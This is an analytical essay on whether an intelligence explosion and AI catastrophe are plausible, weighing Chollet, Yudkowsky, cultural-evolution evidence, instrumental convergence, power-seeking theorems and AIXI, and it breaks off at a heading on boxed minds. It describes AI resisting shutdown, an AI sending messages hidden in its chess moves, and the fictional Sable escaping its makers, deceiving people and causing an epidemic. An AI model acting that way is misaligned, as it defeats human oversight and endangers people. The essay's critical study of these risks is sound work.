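In November 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, published an essay that his website now lists as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", though the original title called such an explosion impossible. Chollet objects to picturing the mind as a "brain in jar" that could become ever more intelligent whatever its situation. He thinks intelligence is always specialised, so that an octopus is good at the problems octopuses face and a person at human ones. He doubts that a new human brain put into an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because it has built-in assumptions about hands, a mouth and a moving head. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

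Chollet argues that upbringing matters just as much. Feral children, who grow up without human company, never fully acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language of perhaps 5,000 words and never seen writing. If brains mattered most, he argues, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power, and they don't. He believes most human problem-solving ability is in books, tools and institutions. It has taken billions of brains thousands of years to get close to building a superhuman AI, and he concludes that no single AI could build a better one by itself.

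### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He knows of no leading writer on the subject who thinks that a mind can solve problems independently of its environment. He thinks the dispute is about how much experience a good general learner needs.

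He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives

P(heads on the next toss) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at one half before the first toss, and at about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A specialised rule that always predicts 0.73 will do slightly better if that is the coin's true bias, but badly if the bias is 0.07. Laplace's rule handles both coins and loses little by being general. Over 1,000 tosses, even knowing the best fixed probability in advance would save at most log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits, of total logarithmic loss. People are more general still, since they would also notice a coin that repeated heads, tails, tails. The no free lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, and the vast majority of those worlds contain no patterns, while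 ours contains many.

Yudkowsky therefore isn't troubled by Chollet's octopus example. He supposes an AI that takes three days to learn to use an octopus's body, and argues that proving a learner needs some experience doesn't prove that it needs a lot. That is correct, but his example doesn't prove that a learner needs only a little, because the three days are as hypothetical as the death of Chollet's human brain in the octopus's body.

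He compares the upbringing that feral children lack to light. The visual part of the brain doesn't develop properly in a child who grows up in darkness, although much of its design is inherited. Genes can evolve to rely on anything that is always present, and children have always had other people around them. The failure of feral children to develop normally would then show that human brains need company, but not how much information that company supplies or whether a mind of another design would need it. The cases are also poor evidence because there are few of them, many of the children suffered severe neglect, and some may have had disabilities from birth.

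He thinks the argument from geniuses fails because people are too alike. If a mental ability required ten inherited parts, each found in half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts. Complicated abilities must therefore be common to nearly everyone, and a genius like John von Neumann had a slightly better version of the standard brain. The smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not mean that people couldn't reach the Moon. Similarly, von Neumann's failure to take over the world is weak evidence that a mind of a different design would fail, though it doesn't show that such a mind would succeed.

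Yudkowsky also doubts that civilisation is as much cleverer than its members as Chollet suggests. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a single game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. Speech is a slow way to connect brains, so a thousand of them don't think a thousand times as well as one. But Kasparov had studied generations of recorded games. His victory shows how badly people pool their thinking during a game, and doesn't show how he would have played if he'd had to invent chess theory himself.

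### Apes with a human upbringing

Wild chimpanzees lack both a human brain and a human upbringing, so comparing them with humans can't show which of the two matters more. A few chimpanzees, however, have been raised by humans. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her with their baby son Donald for nine months. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never spoke, while Donald began to copy her bark for food. Another couple, Keith and Catherine Hayes, later spent years training a chimpanzee, Viki, who learned to say about four words. Apes have poor control of their voices, and others have learned many hand signs, but none has acquired a grammar like a child's.

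*Limits to Learning*, a forum post that applies theories of cultural evolution to AI, claims that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence. It attributes our success to an inborn habit of constantly imitating others, which lets each generation start with what the last one had found. This habit may well be crucial, but because it is inborn, it counts as a difference between brains, as does the ability to copy accurately.

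### The explorers who starved

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) inspired that post, collected cases in which well-equipped explorers died where local people lived well. In May 1845 Sir John Franklin left England to find the Northwest Passage. He had two reinforced ships with steam engines, food for three years and more than a thousand books on each ship. In September 1846 ice trapped the ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. By April 1848 Franklin and 23 others were dead. The remaining 105 men abandoned the ships and headed south on foot, and all of them died. Cut marks on some of the men's bones show that others had eaten them.

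The Netsilik, an Inuit people, raised families in the same place. In winter they lived in snow houses and hunted seals through the sea ice. The hunter used dogs to find a breathing hole under the snow, checked by smell that a seal still visited it, and felt its shape with a curved piece of antler. Then he laid a wisp of down over the opening and waited, often for hours, for the down to move. The head of his harpoon came off inside the seal but stayed attached to a line. At home the family burned the blubber in a stone lamp, which also melted ice for drinking water. Franklin's men were no less intelligent, but they would have had to invent most of these methods at once, because a harpoon is useless to someone who can't find the breathing hole.

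Roald Amundsen reached the same island in 1903 and stayed for two winters. He learned from the Netsilik how to dress in furs, drive dogs and build snow houses, and then sailed on to complete the passage. These skills had presumably taken many generations to develop, and he learned them in a couple of years, at least well enough to live there.

Feedback in these environments can also mislead. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills, stranded in the Australian interior, lived largely on nardoo, a fern that local people ate. They wasted away even though it filled their stomachs, probably because they hadn't prepared it in the traditional way, which reduces an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. People have little reason to suspect a plant that satisfies their hunger while slowly killing them. The men's companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha people.

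Such stories support only a limited conclusion. Franklin's men were already sick, and 105 people travelling together probably needed more food than the best hunters could have found, since the few hundred Netsilik lived in small groups spread over a wide area. Choosing cases of lost explorers also selects for failure. The cases show that clever adults can't replace a large body of local knowledge in a few months while starving. A machine that didn't need to eat might have longer to work things out.

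### Children, apes and puzzle boxes

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tests covered space, quantity and cause, and included tracking a reward hidden under one of several moving cups. The social tests covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what someone else was trying to do.

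| Group | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | 68% correct | 74% correct |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33–36% |

Henrich and others take this as a sign that people are born with a special gift for learning from each other, but with general intelligence much like an ape's. Most of the apes were well past infancy, however, which complicates that interpretation. In 2014, Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. The two-year-olds did about as well as the apes on physical tasks, but the four-year-olds did better than the apes, which had hardly improved with age. The four-year-olds had also had two more years of language and instruction, so this result doesn't separate the effects of brains and knowledge either.

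David Leavens and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2019. Children in such studies come from ordinary homes and often sit with a parent, while many of the apes grew up in institutions and are tested through a barrier by a member of another species. These differences may explain part of the gap in social scores.

Lewis Dean and colleagues tested the accumulation of knowledge more directly in an experiment published in 2012. They gave groups a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the solution to the one before and gave a better reward. One of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage within 30 hours, and no capuchin monkey reached it in 53 hours. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-old children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children showed each other what to do, copied each other and sometimes shared their rewards, which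 the chimpanzees almost never did. Children who received more help got further.

Later work has narrowed the contrast. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that 66 chimpanzees in Zambia had failed to work out how to use a peanut dispenser in three months. After the researchers trained one animal in each group, 14 others learned to use it. Chimpanzees can apparently learn a skill from others that none of them had invented. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in the same year that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, since several other animals accumulate some culture and then stop. If they are right, something about human minds lets accumulation continue, which makes the roles of brains and accumulation even harder to separate.

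### Does accumulation need understanding?

A tradition can improve without anyone understanding why. In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, chains of five people adjusted weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person had five attempts and could see the settings and results of the previous person's last two. The wheels were much faster by the end of the chain, but the last people were no better than the first at predicting which of two wheels would win. Seal hunting and nardoo cooking may have developed in a similar way. François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud object that such theories neglect technical reasoning, which people need even to judge what is worth copying.

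How much a machine could gain from intelligence alone depends on whether reasoning can replace trial and error. If useful traditions come mostly from blind variation, a cleverer newcomer still has to go through most of the trials. An engineer who knew mechanics could have skipped them and set the wheel's weights well at the first attempt, but that knowledge of mechanics came from other people's experiments.

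### A language without a teacher

The best-documented case of a small group inventing something profound comes from Nicaragua, where deaf pupils created a sign language. Until the late 1970s most deaf Nicaraguans grew up apart from one another, using gestures they had worked out with their families. In 1977 a school in Managua began a programme for about 50 deaf children, and by 1983 it and a new vocational school had more than 400 deaf pupils. The teachers taught lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success. On the buses and in the playground, the pupils combined their home gestures into a shared system, and younger children who learned it turned it into a full language.

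In 2004 Ann Senghas and colleagues showed a cartoon to 30 Nicaraguan signers, ten from each of three waves of pupils, and asked them to retell it. In one scene a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball wobbles down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans who gestured while telling the story showed the wobbling and the descent in a single movement, and the oldest signers mostly did the same. The younger signers usually made two signs in sequence, one for the wobbling and one for the descent. Combining separate parts by rule is a basic property of language, and the children who introduced it had no example of it in the signing around them.

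This is strong evidence that human brains contribute something that no teacher supplies. It is also an exceptionally fast case of accumulation. A deaf child alone in a hearing family develops useful gestures but not a full language. Developing one took dozens of children who met daily, and then younger children who learned from them. The children also had families, a school and a shared physical world to talk about.

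Individuals can also invent a great deal on their own. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who couldn't read any language, spent about 12 years devising a writing system for Cherokee and completed it in 1821. He had seen white settlers communicate by marks on paper, so he knew that such a system was possible.

### The exchange under Byrnes's post

The same disagreement appeared in 2025 in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, where Byrnes forecasts that a machine will learn as the brain does and mature in weeks. He had written that a correct theory of the cortex would yield simulations that can do everything a cortex does, from seeing to founding companies. A commenter objected that a human brain is useless without 5 to 15 years of training, much of it from adults, so the right algorithm might do nothing interesting in the wrong surroundings. The commenter knew of several brilliant people who had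 little schooling, but no brilliant feral children.

Byrnes changed his wording to say that a correct theory "could be turned into" such simulations, but he kept his main point. He argued that energetic people with a library or an Internet connection teach themselves all sorts of subjects, and that humanity as a whole invented language, science and technology with no outside teacher. Yudkowsky had made the second point in the MIRI reply to Chollet, writing that "we didn't learn from aliens". When the commenter said that inventing language probably took centuries or millennia, Byrnes cited the Nicaraguan children.

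Another commenter pointed to a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel in which simulated agents, starting from random settings, developed a simple language. The agents moved among coloured landmarks and could send each other abstract symbols. They shared a reward, so an agent did better if it could tell another where to go, and they came to use particular symbols for particular landmarks, actions and agents. The experiment supports the idea that grammar-like communication can arise without an existing language to copy. But the researchers supplied the symbols, the shared reward and a reason to communicate, and no agent had to learn anything about the real world.

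Byrnes and his first critic can both be right. Humanity did teach itself, but no one did it alone. It took an enormous number of people copying one another over thousands of generations and correcting their mistakes when boats sank or crops failed. The training environment that Byrnes thinks would suffice includes some practice simulations, such as stacking blocks, and free two-way access to the Internet, "especially YouTube". That would give the machine the results of humanity's learning and plenty of people to imitate, which is most of what the critic said it needed.

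### What carries over to a machine

A machine would also need contact with the world. Copying and speed would not let it discover by thought alone that nardoo is harmful, any more than they would let Kruel's boxed toddler learn to manipulate people it had never met. A machine that reads everything still gets only what somebody has recorded. Franklin's libraries evidently didn't equip his men to live as the Netsilik did, though anthropologists have since written down much of what the Netsilik knew, so a modern reader is much better placed than Franklin was.

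Machines can pass on knowledge much more easily than people can. Every person starts with almost no knowledge, spends about two decades learning, and dies without passing on most of what they know. A trained machine can pass on everything it has learned by copying a file. At 100 gigabits a second, copying one terabyte takes 80 seconds. Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages convey information at around 39 bits a second. At that rate, conveying the same number of bits would take some 6,500 years. Much of the file may be redundant, and only a machine of compatible design can use it, but the advantage is still very large.

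The argument that human power came from large numbers of people applies only partly to AI. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* compared a few superhuman AIs to a few modern people among chimpanzees, who couldn't quickly build modern society. Humans took about 300,000 years to build it, and the commenter thinks progress was roughly proportional to population. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If they lived for 20 years on average, they lived 2.3 trillion years in total. A million copies of a machine, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, would need about 23,000 years to match that. But if only a thousandth of all human time went into discovering anything useful, the copies would need 23 years, and the true fraction could be smaller. These figures apply to a machine that has to repeat the whole process, whereas one that can read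 starts from present knowledge and has to discover only what comes next.

A million identical copies may also achieve less than a million people would, because the copies are likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Derex and Robert Boyd found in 2016 that groups working on a virtual problem made more progress when members could see only some of the others' work, because different parts of the group explored different solutions. Copies that instantly shared everything could lose this benefit unless somebody made them differ.

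Speed helps only with the part of the work that doesn't involve waiting. If a fraction w of a project consists of waiting for the world and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster but waiting does not, a project that spends 2 per cent of its time waiting goes about 48 times as fast. At 10 per cent it goes just under 10 times as fast, and at 50 per cent twice as fast. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but could experiment only on computers, progress might speed up by a factor of 50, which implies about 2 per cent waiting. That share seems possible for software but would be very low for farming, medicine or Arctic survival, where people learned much of what they know by seeing what happened over a season or a lifetime.

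## Does the case for danger assume too much prior knowledge?

Most of the main arguments for catastrophic risk assume that an AI knows a good deal about the world by the time it becomes dangerous, but not that it starts out with this knowledge. Applied to a mind that knows nothing, they show at most that it would have a reason to learn. The objection that they assume too much knowledge is much weaker against recent versions, which concern AIs trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

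### The chess robot and the off switch

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made one of the first systematic arguments that an AI with a harmless goal could be dangerous. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, considers a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. More computers would improve its play, so it will try to break into other machines. It will also resist any change to its goals, because a robot that came to enjoy checkers would play less chess. The paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), calls these "drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers counteract them.

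Omohundro's argument requires the AI to have "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". In an article on the site of his company, Self-Aware Systems, a chess-playing robot breaks into other computers "if the robot learns about the internet" and realises that they could help it play better. It seeks money once it discovers that money buys chess books and electricity. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) starts from the premise that "being turned off means that you play no chess". This may be true of a particular robot, but the robot won't act on the premise unless it believes it.

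Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some means would help an agent achieve its aims "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He says a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the real instrumental reasons for its actions, but recognising them also takes knowledge. Bostrom allows that an agent without the technology to turn raw matter into something useful may find that collecting matter isn't worth the effort.

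An agent can have a reason to do something without knowing it. A thirsty castaway has a reason to walk over the next hill if there is a spring behind it, but will probably stay on the beach if nothing suggests that the spring exists. Similarly, a boxed mind with a goal has a reason to guard against being switched off if it has an off switch, but will probably not try if nothing suggests that the switch exists. Even a correct suspicion might not be enough. Suppose the mind thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that something could shut it down, and it can send any of a thousand signals. If it considers each signal as likely to cause a shutdown as to prevent one, the suspicion gives it no reason to send any of them.

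The argument therefore fails to predict how a blank mind would behave, but the objection does not affect it as a prediction about an agent that has learned how its world works. Omohundro presented it in this second way, since he expected AIs to acquire these tendencies as they learned and improved themselves.

### Goals that refer to nothing outside the machine

A deeper objection is that some goals would give an AI no interest in the world even if it knew all about it. *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever*, a LessWrong discussion of an AI with no ordinary means of output, gives the example of an AI factoring a large number. One commenter disagreed with the common argument that such an AI would want a faster processor, because its goal makes no reference to real-world time and adding one would be hard or impossible extra work. The commenter thought the AI would be more likely to want extra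 memory. But an AI that could alter its own memory might just record the problem as solved.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from the Utrecht University project Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes a similar argument about Omohundro's chess robot. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, which consists of positions and legal moves. Threatening a grandmaster isn't a legal move, so the program won't consider it however much computing power it has. If somebody taught chess to a military drone that could already identify and kill people, it might well kill its opponent, but then the designers would have put killing into its search space.

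AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, fits this description. It never tried to get more processors for its training because its search covered only chess positions. Ignorance was only part of the reason, since even a program that contained every physics textbook would make no use of them if it planned only in terms of chess.

How far the objection extends depends on how the designers specify the goal. "Factor this number" could mean returning two numbers whose product is the one received, or bringing about a world in which somebody has found the factors. The second goal concerns physical events, so power cuts and extra computers affect whether it is achieved. Bostrom gives the example of an AI with this kind of goal, which is to calculate as many decimal places of pi as possible. Even a modest physical goal may have no natural stopping point. An agent that had made exactly 32 paperclips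 could use extra resources to keep recounting them, if it preferred no other use for those resources.

Omohundro makes a related distinction between a robot whose goal is to win games and one whose goal is a large number in the memory register that counts its wins. The second might just increase the number, but the register is a physical object, and an agent that understood this would have a reason to protect it.

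Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that an AI playing against people receives information about them. Suppose that the only connection to the world for AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, were a chessboard. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so an opponent's move carries at most about 5 bits, and 40 moves carry about 200. AIXI could use this information to work out what sort of thing was choosing the moves. It could also encode messages in its own moves, offering its services to anyone who promised to let it win. This scenario is fanciful, but it follows from AIXI's design, whereas AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to explain its opponent. The objection therefore defeats the claim that every goal produces dangerous drives, but it doesn't apply to an agent that plans in terms of the real world.

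### Why an ignorant agent would want information

For an agent whose goal does concern the world, information is itself one of the convergent means. Bostrom includes it under better thinking, and the reasoning comes from decision theory. Let U(a) be the payoff from action a, and let O be something the agent could observe before it acts. Then

E_O[max_a E(U(a) | O)] ≥ max_a E(U(a))

The left-hand side is the agent's expected payoff if it observes before choosing, and the right-hand side is its expected payoff if it chooses straight away. Observing first can't be worse on average, because the agent can ignore what it sees and choose as it would have anyway. The difference between the two sides is the value of the information.

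Suppose a mind wants to calculate digits of pi and can throw one switch. It thinks the switch is equally likely to add memory, which would gain it 1,000 digits, or to damage its processor, which would lose it 2,000. Throwing the switch blindly would lose 500 digits on average, so it leaves the switch alone. If it could find out for certain what the switch does, it would throw the switch only if it added memory and would gain 500 digits on average, so it should be willing to give up almost 500 digits to find out. A test that is right 90 per cent of the time would be worth 350 digits, but one that is right only 60 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because throwing the switch after an encouraging result would still lose 200 digits on average.

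This is probably the best answer to the objection that the case for danger assumes too much prior knowledge. The calculation includes nothing about people, the Internet or electricity. An agent with very little knowledge could still have a reason to investigate, and what it found would help it decide what to investigate next.

However, the agent has reason to run a test only if it thinks the good outcome is likely enough. If it gave that outcome a probability of one in a million, perfect information would be worth a thousandth of a digit, so even a test that took only as long as calculating one digit wouldn't be worthwhile. If it gave the outcome a probability of zero, no test would be worth anything. Solomonoff induction avoids zeros by giving some weight to every world a computer could simulate, but real learners don't consider every world.

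Suspicion isn't enough either, because the agent has to know what would count as a test. A blank mind doesn't know that a certain reading is right 90 per cent of the time, because that is a fact about the world. It could try things at random and see what happened, as babies seem to, or its designers could build in some curiosity. Even that would fail in the strict box, where nothing the mind did could change what it observed. The two sides of the inequality would be equal, so all information would be worthless to it.

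Bostrom also notes that the formal model leaves out complications, such as the possibility that other agents can see what one knows. The model assumes that looking uses no resources and carries no risk, but a mind that could test the switch only by throwing it would have to risk its processor.

### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of the instrumental convergence thesis mathematically. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. A reward function gives each state a score, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The optimal policy collects the most reward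 on average, with later rewards discounted.

They define the power an agent has in state s as

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the most discounted reward that the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, and E averages over many possible reward functions. The fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state for ever, for instance because somebody has switched it off, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states is better has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

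The theorem depends on a kind of symmetry. Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left one shuts it down permanently, and the right one takes it to a room with three doors, each leading to a different place where it can stay for ever. If the agent cares only about the long run, it will choose whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. Pressing the right button is therefore optimal in the other 18, or three quarters of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove far more generally that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, most reward functions make the first action at least as good as the second. This is a useful reply to people who think the idea of a power-seeking machine merely projects human ambition onto machines.

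But a policy is optimal only for a particular environment, and the theorem takes the environment's transition function as given. The agent in the example presses the right button because of where it leads. An agent that couldn't tell the buttons apart would press each half the time, whatever it wanted. In many environments it could learn by trying both, but it couldn't learn about permanent shutdown this way, because it wouldn't be running afterwards. It would have to learn about shutdown some other way, perhaps by watching another machine stop or reading a manual. The theorem doesn't predict what an agent without knowledge of its environment would do. Turner and colleagues don't suggest otherwise. They expect later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, and make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible.

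Some of that work now exists. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with the weaker condition that changing some setting of a decision-maker, such as its goal, can redirect it towards different outcomes. Such a decision-maker need not plan perfectly, but it must know enough for a change of goal to change what it does. The agent that can't tell its buttons apart would behave the same way with any goal. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued that, under simplifying assumptions, a trained agent whose goal is consistent with the rewards it received in training would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Turner has since warned against using the original theorem as evidence about trained systems, because they don't follow optimal policies for randomly chosen rewards.

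The theory also has exceptions. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second action is twice as likely to be optimal because seeking power can be a detour. Similarly, a city's main station has trains to more places than the local one, but most passengers may still do better to start from the local one.

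In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list of means by supposing that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent wants. Gallow observes that Bostrom recommends humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means. He chose the agent's desires at random and found that a rational agent would lean towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and allow more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other means on the list, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly. His criticism would apply even to an agent that knew everything about its situation.

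Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model that includes resources explicitly. It divides the universe into regions, and an agent may care about some of them and be indifferent to others. If a project in a region it doesn't care about would produce more resources than it uses, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them, the agent can carry it out without losing anything it values and use the extra resources elsewhere. The model is meant to answer people who expect a powerful AI to leave humans alone, because an AI's indifference to a region wouldn't protect whoever lived there.

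The model's agent selects the best of all physically possible strategies, so it has to know what every action in every region would do, including how much energy it takes to build a solar panel and how much the panel yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they are describing what a sufficiently powerful agent would do "assuming it could find some way to do it". For a mind that starts with no knowledge, that assumption covers nearly everything in dispute. The model still shows what an agent would have reason to do as it learned.

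### When an ideal reasoner never learns

Even an ideal reasoner such as AIXI, given good inputs and outputs, may never learn to correct its mistakes. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave extremely badly forever.

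Their main construction is a prior that gives most of its weight to a world in which any departure from a certain policy leads to hell, where the reward is zero forever. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 0.1 at each step for staying in a room, and the maximum is 1. Its prior assigns a 95 per cent chance that opening the door leads to hell and a 5 per cent chance that it leads to a reward of 1 at every step. The expected reward for opening the door is then 0.05 a step, half as much as for staying. There is in fact no hell, but AIXI never finds out, because both hypotheses predict exactly what it observes while it stays in the room, so the odds between them remain at 19 to 1. For almost any policy that a computer can carry out, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow it, as long as the policy's expected reward isn't too close to zero.

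The usual reply is that data eventually overwhelms the prior, which is true of many ordinary problems. If a mind begins by thinking the true theory a million times less likely than a rival, and each observation is twice as probable under the true theory as under the rival, then 20 observations make the two about equally likely. Another 20 make the true theory about a million times more likely. This requires that the true theory start with a probability above zero, and that the two theories predict different things about the observations that actually arrive.

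A forecaster usually receives the observations that would correct it, whatever it predicts. A weather forecaster who wrongly expects sunshine still sees the rain. But an agent partly chooses its evidence, and AIXI in its room never chooses the observation that would correct it. The mathematics differs accordingly. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that, by most standard measures, no rival can beat his universal predictor in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter found that the corresponding test for agents is uninformative because every policy passes it.

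An agent can escape by exploring. In 2016 Leike and other colleagues of Hutter's studied an agent that now and then picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and behaves for a while as if it were true. In the room with the door, such an agent would pick the optimistic hypothesis about once in 20 tries and walk out. They proved that, in the long run, agents of this kind come to act almost as well as possible from the situation they are in, but exploring may have put them in a bad one. If hell had been real, the agent would have ended up there. In an unknown world, no strategy can investigate everything and also avoid every irreversible mistake.

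This result refutes arguments that treat AIXI as proof that pure intelligence can find out whatever it needs. But it gives us little reason to think practical systems are safe, because nobody chooses their prior by picking an unlucky programming language, and most everyday mistakes can be corrected. A bad prior could also lock an agent into a destructive policy rather than a passive one.

### What the critics find missing

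If prior knowledge were the weak point of the case for danger, we would expect reviews of the literature to say so. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, looking for unstated assumptions. They found papers that describe AI in human terms, treat consciousness or self-awareness as inevitable, and calculate probabilities for events that nobody knows how to predict. Almost none of the papers discussed chips, investment, politics or who owns the data centres. The review criticises this literature for placing AI in a "closed, formalized world".

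They don't single out prior knowledge, but some of their examples show how it enters the argument. In one paper they quote, an intelligence explosion begins with a machine that already has "a critical mass of capabilities". Another says that a dangerous system would presumably have to surpass people in fields such as persuasion, hacking and science. Being good at hacking requires knowing a lot about computers, so these papers include the knowledge in their description of the machine. That is legitimate, because the papers argue that such a machine would be dangerous if it existed, which leaves open whether and how anyone would get one. A reader who forgets the "if" may conclude that intelligence alone would make a machine dangerous.

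The review covers only papers that two academic databases had indexed by September 2024, while much of the argument about AI risk appears in books and on blogs. A paper about what a superintelligence would do doesn't necessarily need to explain who would pay for its chips, and finding that it left an assumption unstated doesn't show that the assumption is false.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, criticizes the argument in more detail. Grace states it in three steps: superhuman AIs will probably pursue goals, most of those goals will be bad for people, and the AIs will be able to take control of the future. She then lists gaps in each step, all of which would remain even if the AI knew everything. An AI might behave helpfully in familiar circumstances without searching for every way to advance a goal. It might care only about the near future, like a player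 absorbed in a timed game. Taking over the world might also be more effort than it is worth to the AI. Grace gives the example of her own wish for some good romance, which she supposes ruling the universe would help a little, but hardly enough to justify the trouble.

Only one of her objections is mainly about knowledge. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in modern America who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his advantage to what other people have discovered and built. On this view, human-level intelligence by itself would get an AI almost nothing, or in her words, "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". Sceptics say something very similar about the brain in a box.

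Grace doesn't think it settles the matter, however. An AI could probably get most of the relevant information by reading the Internet, and her best guess is that AIs would be better than people at extracting it. She thinks the bigger obstacles are that some knowledge exists only in customs, working relationships and the layout of factories, and that much of Bob's power depends on rights and positions that people might refuse to give an AI. She also doubts that one slightly superhuman mind would quickly produce superhuman technology. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but she can't see why anyone would think disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

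### Yudkowsky and Soares's case in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, set out their case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The AI they describe starts with knowledge, because a company has adjusted billions of numbers until the system predicts human writing well, then trained it further to succeed at difficult tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process would produce an AI that pursues goals tenaciously, because tenacity helps with difficult tasks, but that nobody could choose its goals. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People now also satisfy that taste with artificially sweetened soda, which provides almost none. They argue that an AI with similarly strange preferences would use the world's resources to satisfy them rather than to keep people alive.

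In the book's main story, a fictional AI called Sable spends a night working on mathematics problems with 200,000 graphics chips. It decides that it would do better without its makers' restrictions, gets copies of itself out of the company, makes money, recruits human helpers and eventually causes a devastating epidemic. One can doubt almost every step, but Sable learned English, programming and the habits of the people it deceives from its training data. The objection that a machine would have no way of getting the knowledge it needs to be dangerous therefore does not apply to that knowledge.

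The objection applies better to knowledge that nobody has written down. Sable couldn't learn by reading what a particular engineer will do tomorrow, or whether an untested virus spreads as intended. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win partly through technology that people can't foresee, much as the Aztecs couldn't have foreseen guns. The AI might work out some of this technology from published physics and biology, since a fast thinker could draw conclusions that people have missed. The rest would require experiments, with the delays that Kruel emphasised. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore works only if the AI can get the results of those experiments without being stopped, either by doing the work in secret or by having people do it.

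Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we can expect an AI to win without knowing how, just as a beginner can expect a strong chess program to win without being able to predict its moves. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the same comparison. It is a good reason not to demand a detailed account of how an AI would win from people who are worried. But a chess program has the complete rules of its game, while an AI trained on text has an incomplete and sometimes mistaken account of a much larger world. The strength of the comparison depends on how much of what the AI would need to know is already in that account, and on how quickly it could find out the rest.

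## Can a mind without outputs or resources do harm?

A mind without outputs can't harm anyone outside its box, however much it knows. But its builders would want answers from it, and an answer that somebody acts on is an output. A mind that can communicate but owns nothing is a harder case, because it could do great harm if people supplied the money, equipment and labour it lacked. To separate these questions from the earlier ones about ignorance, we can assume for now that the mind knows everything people have ever written down.

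### Sotos's argument

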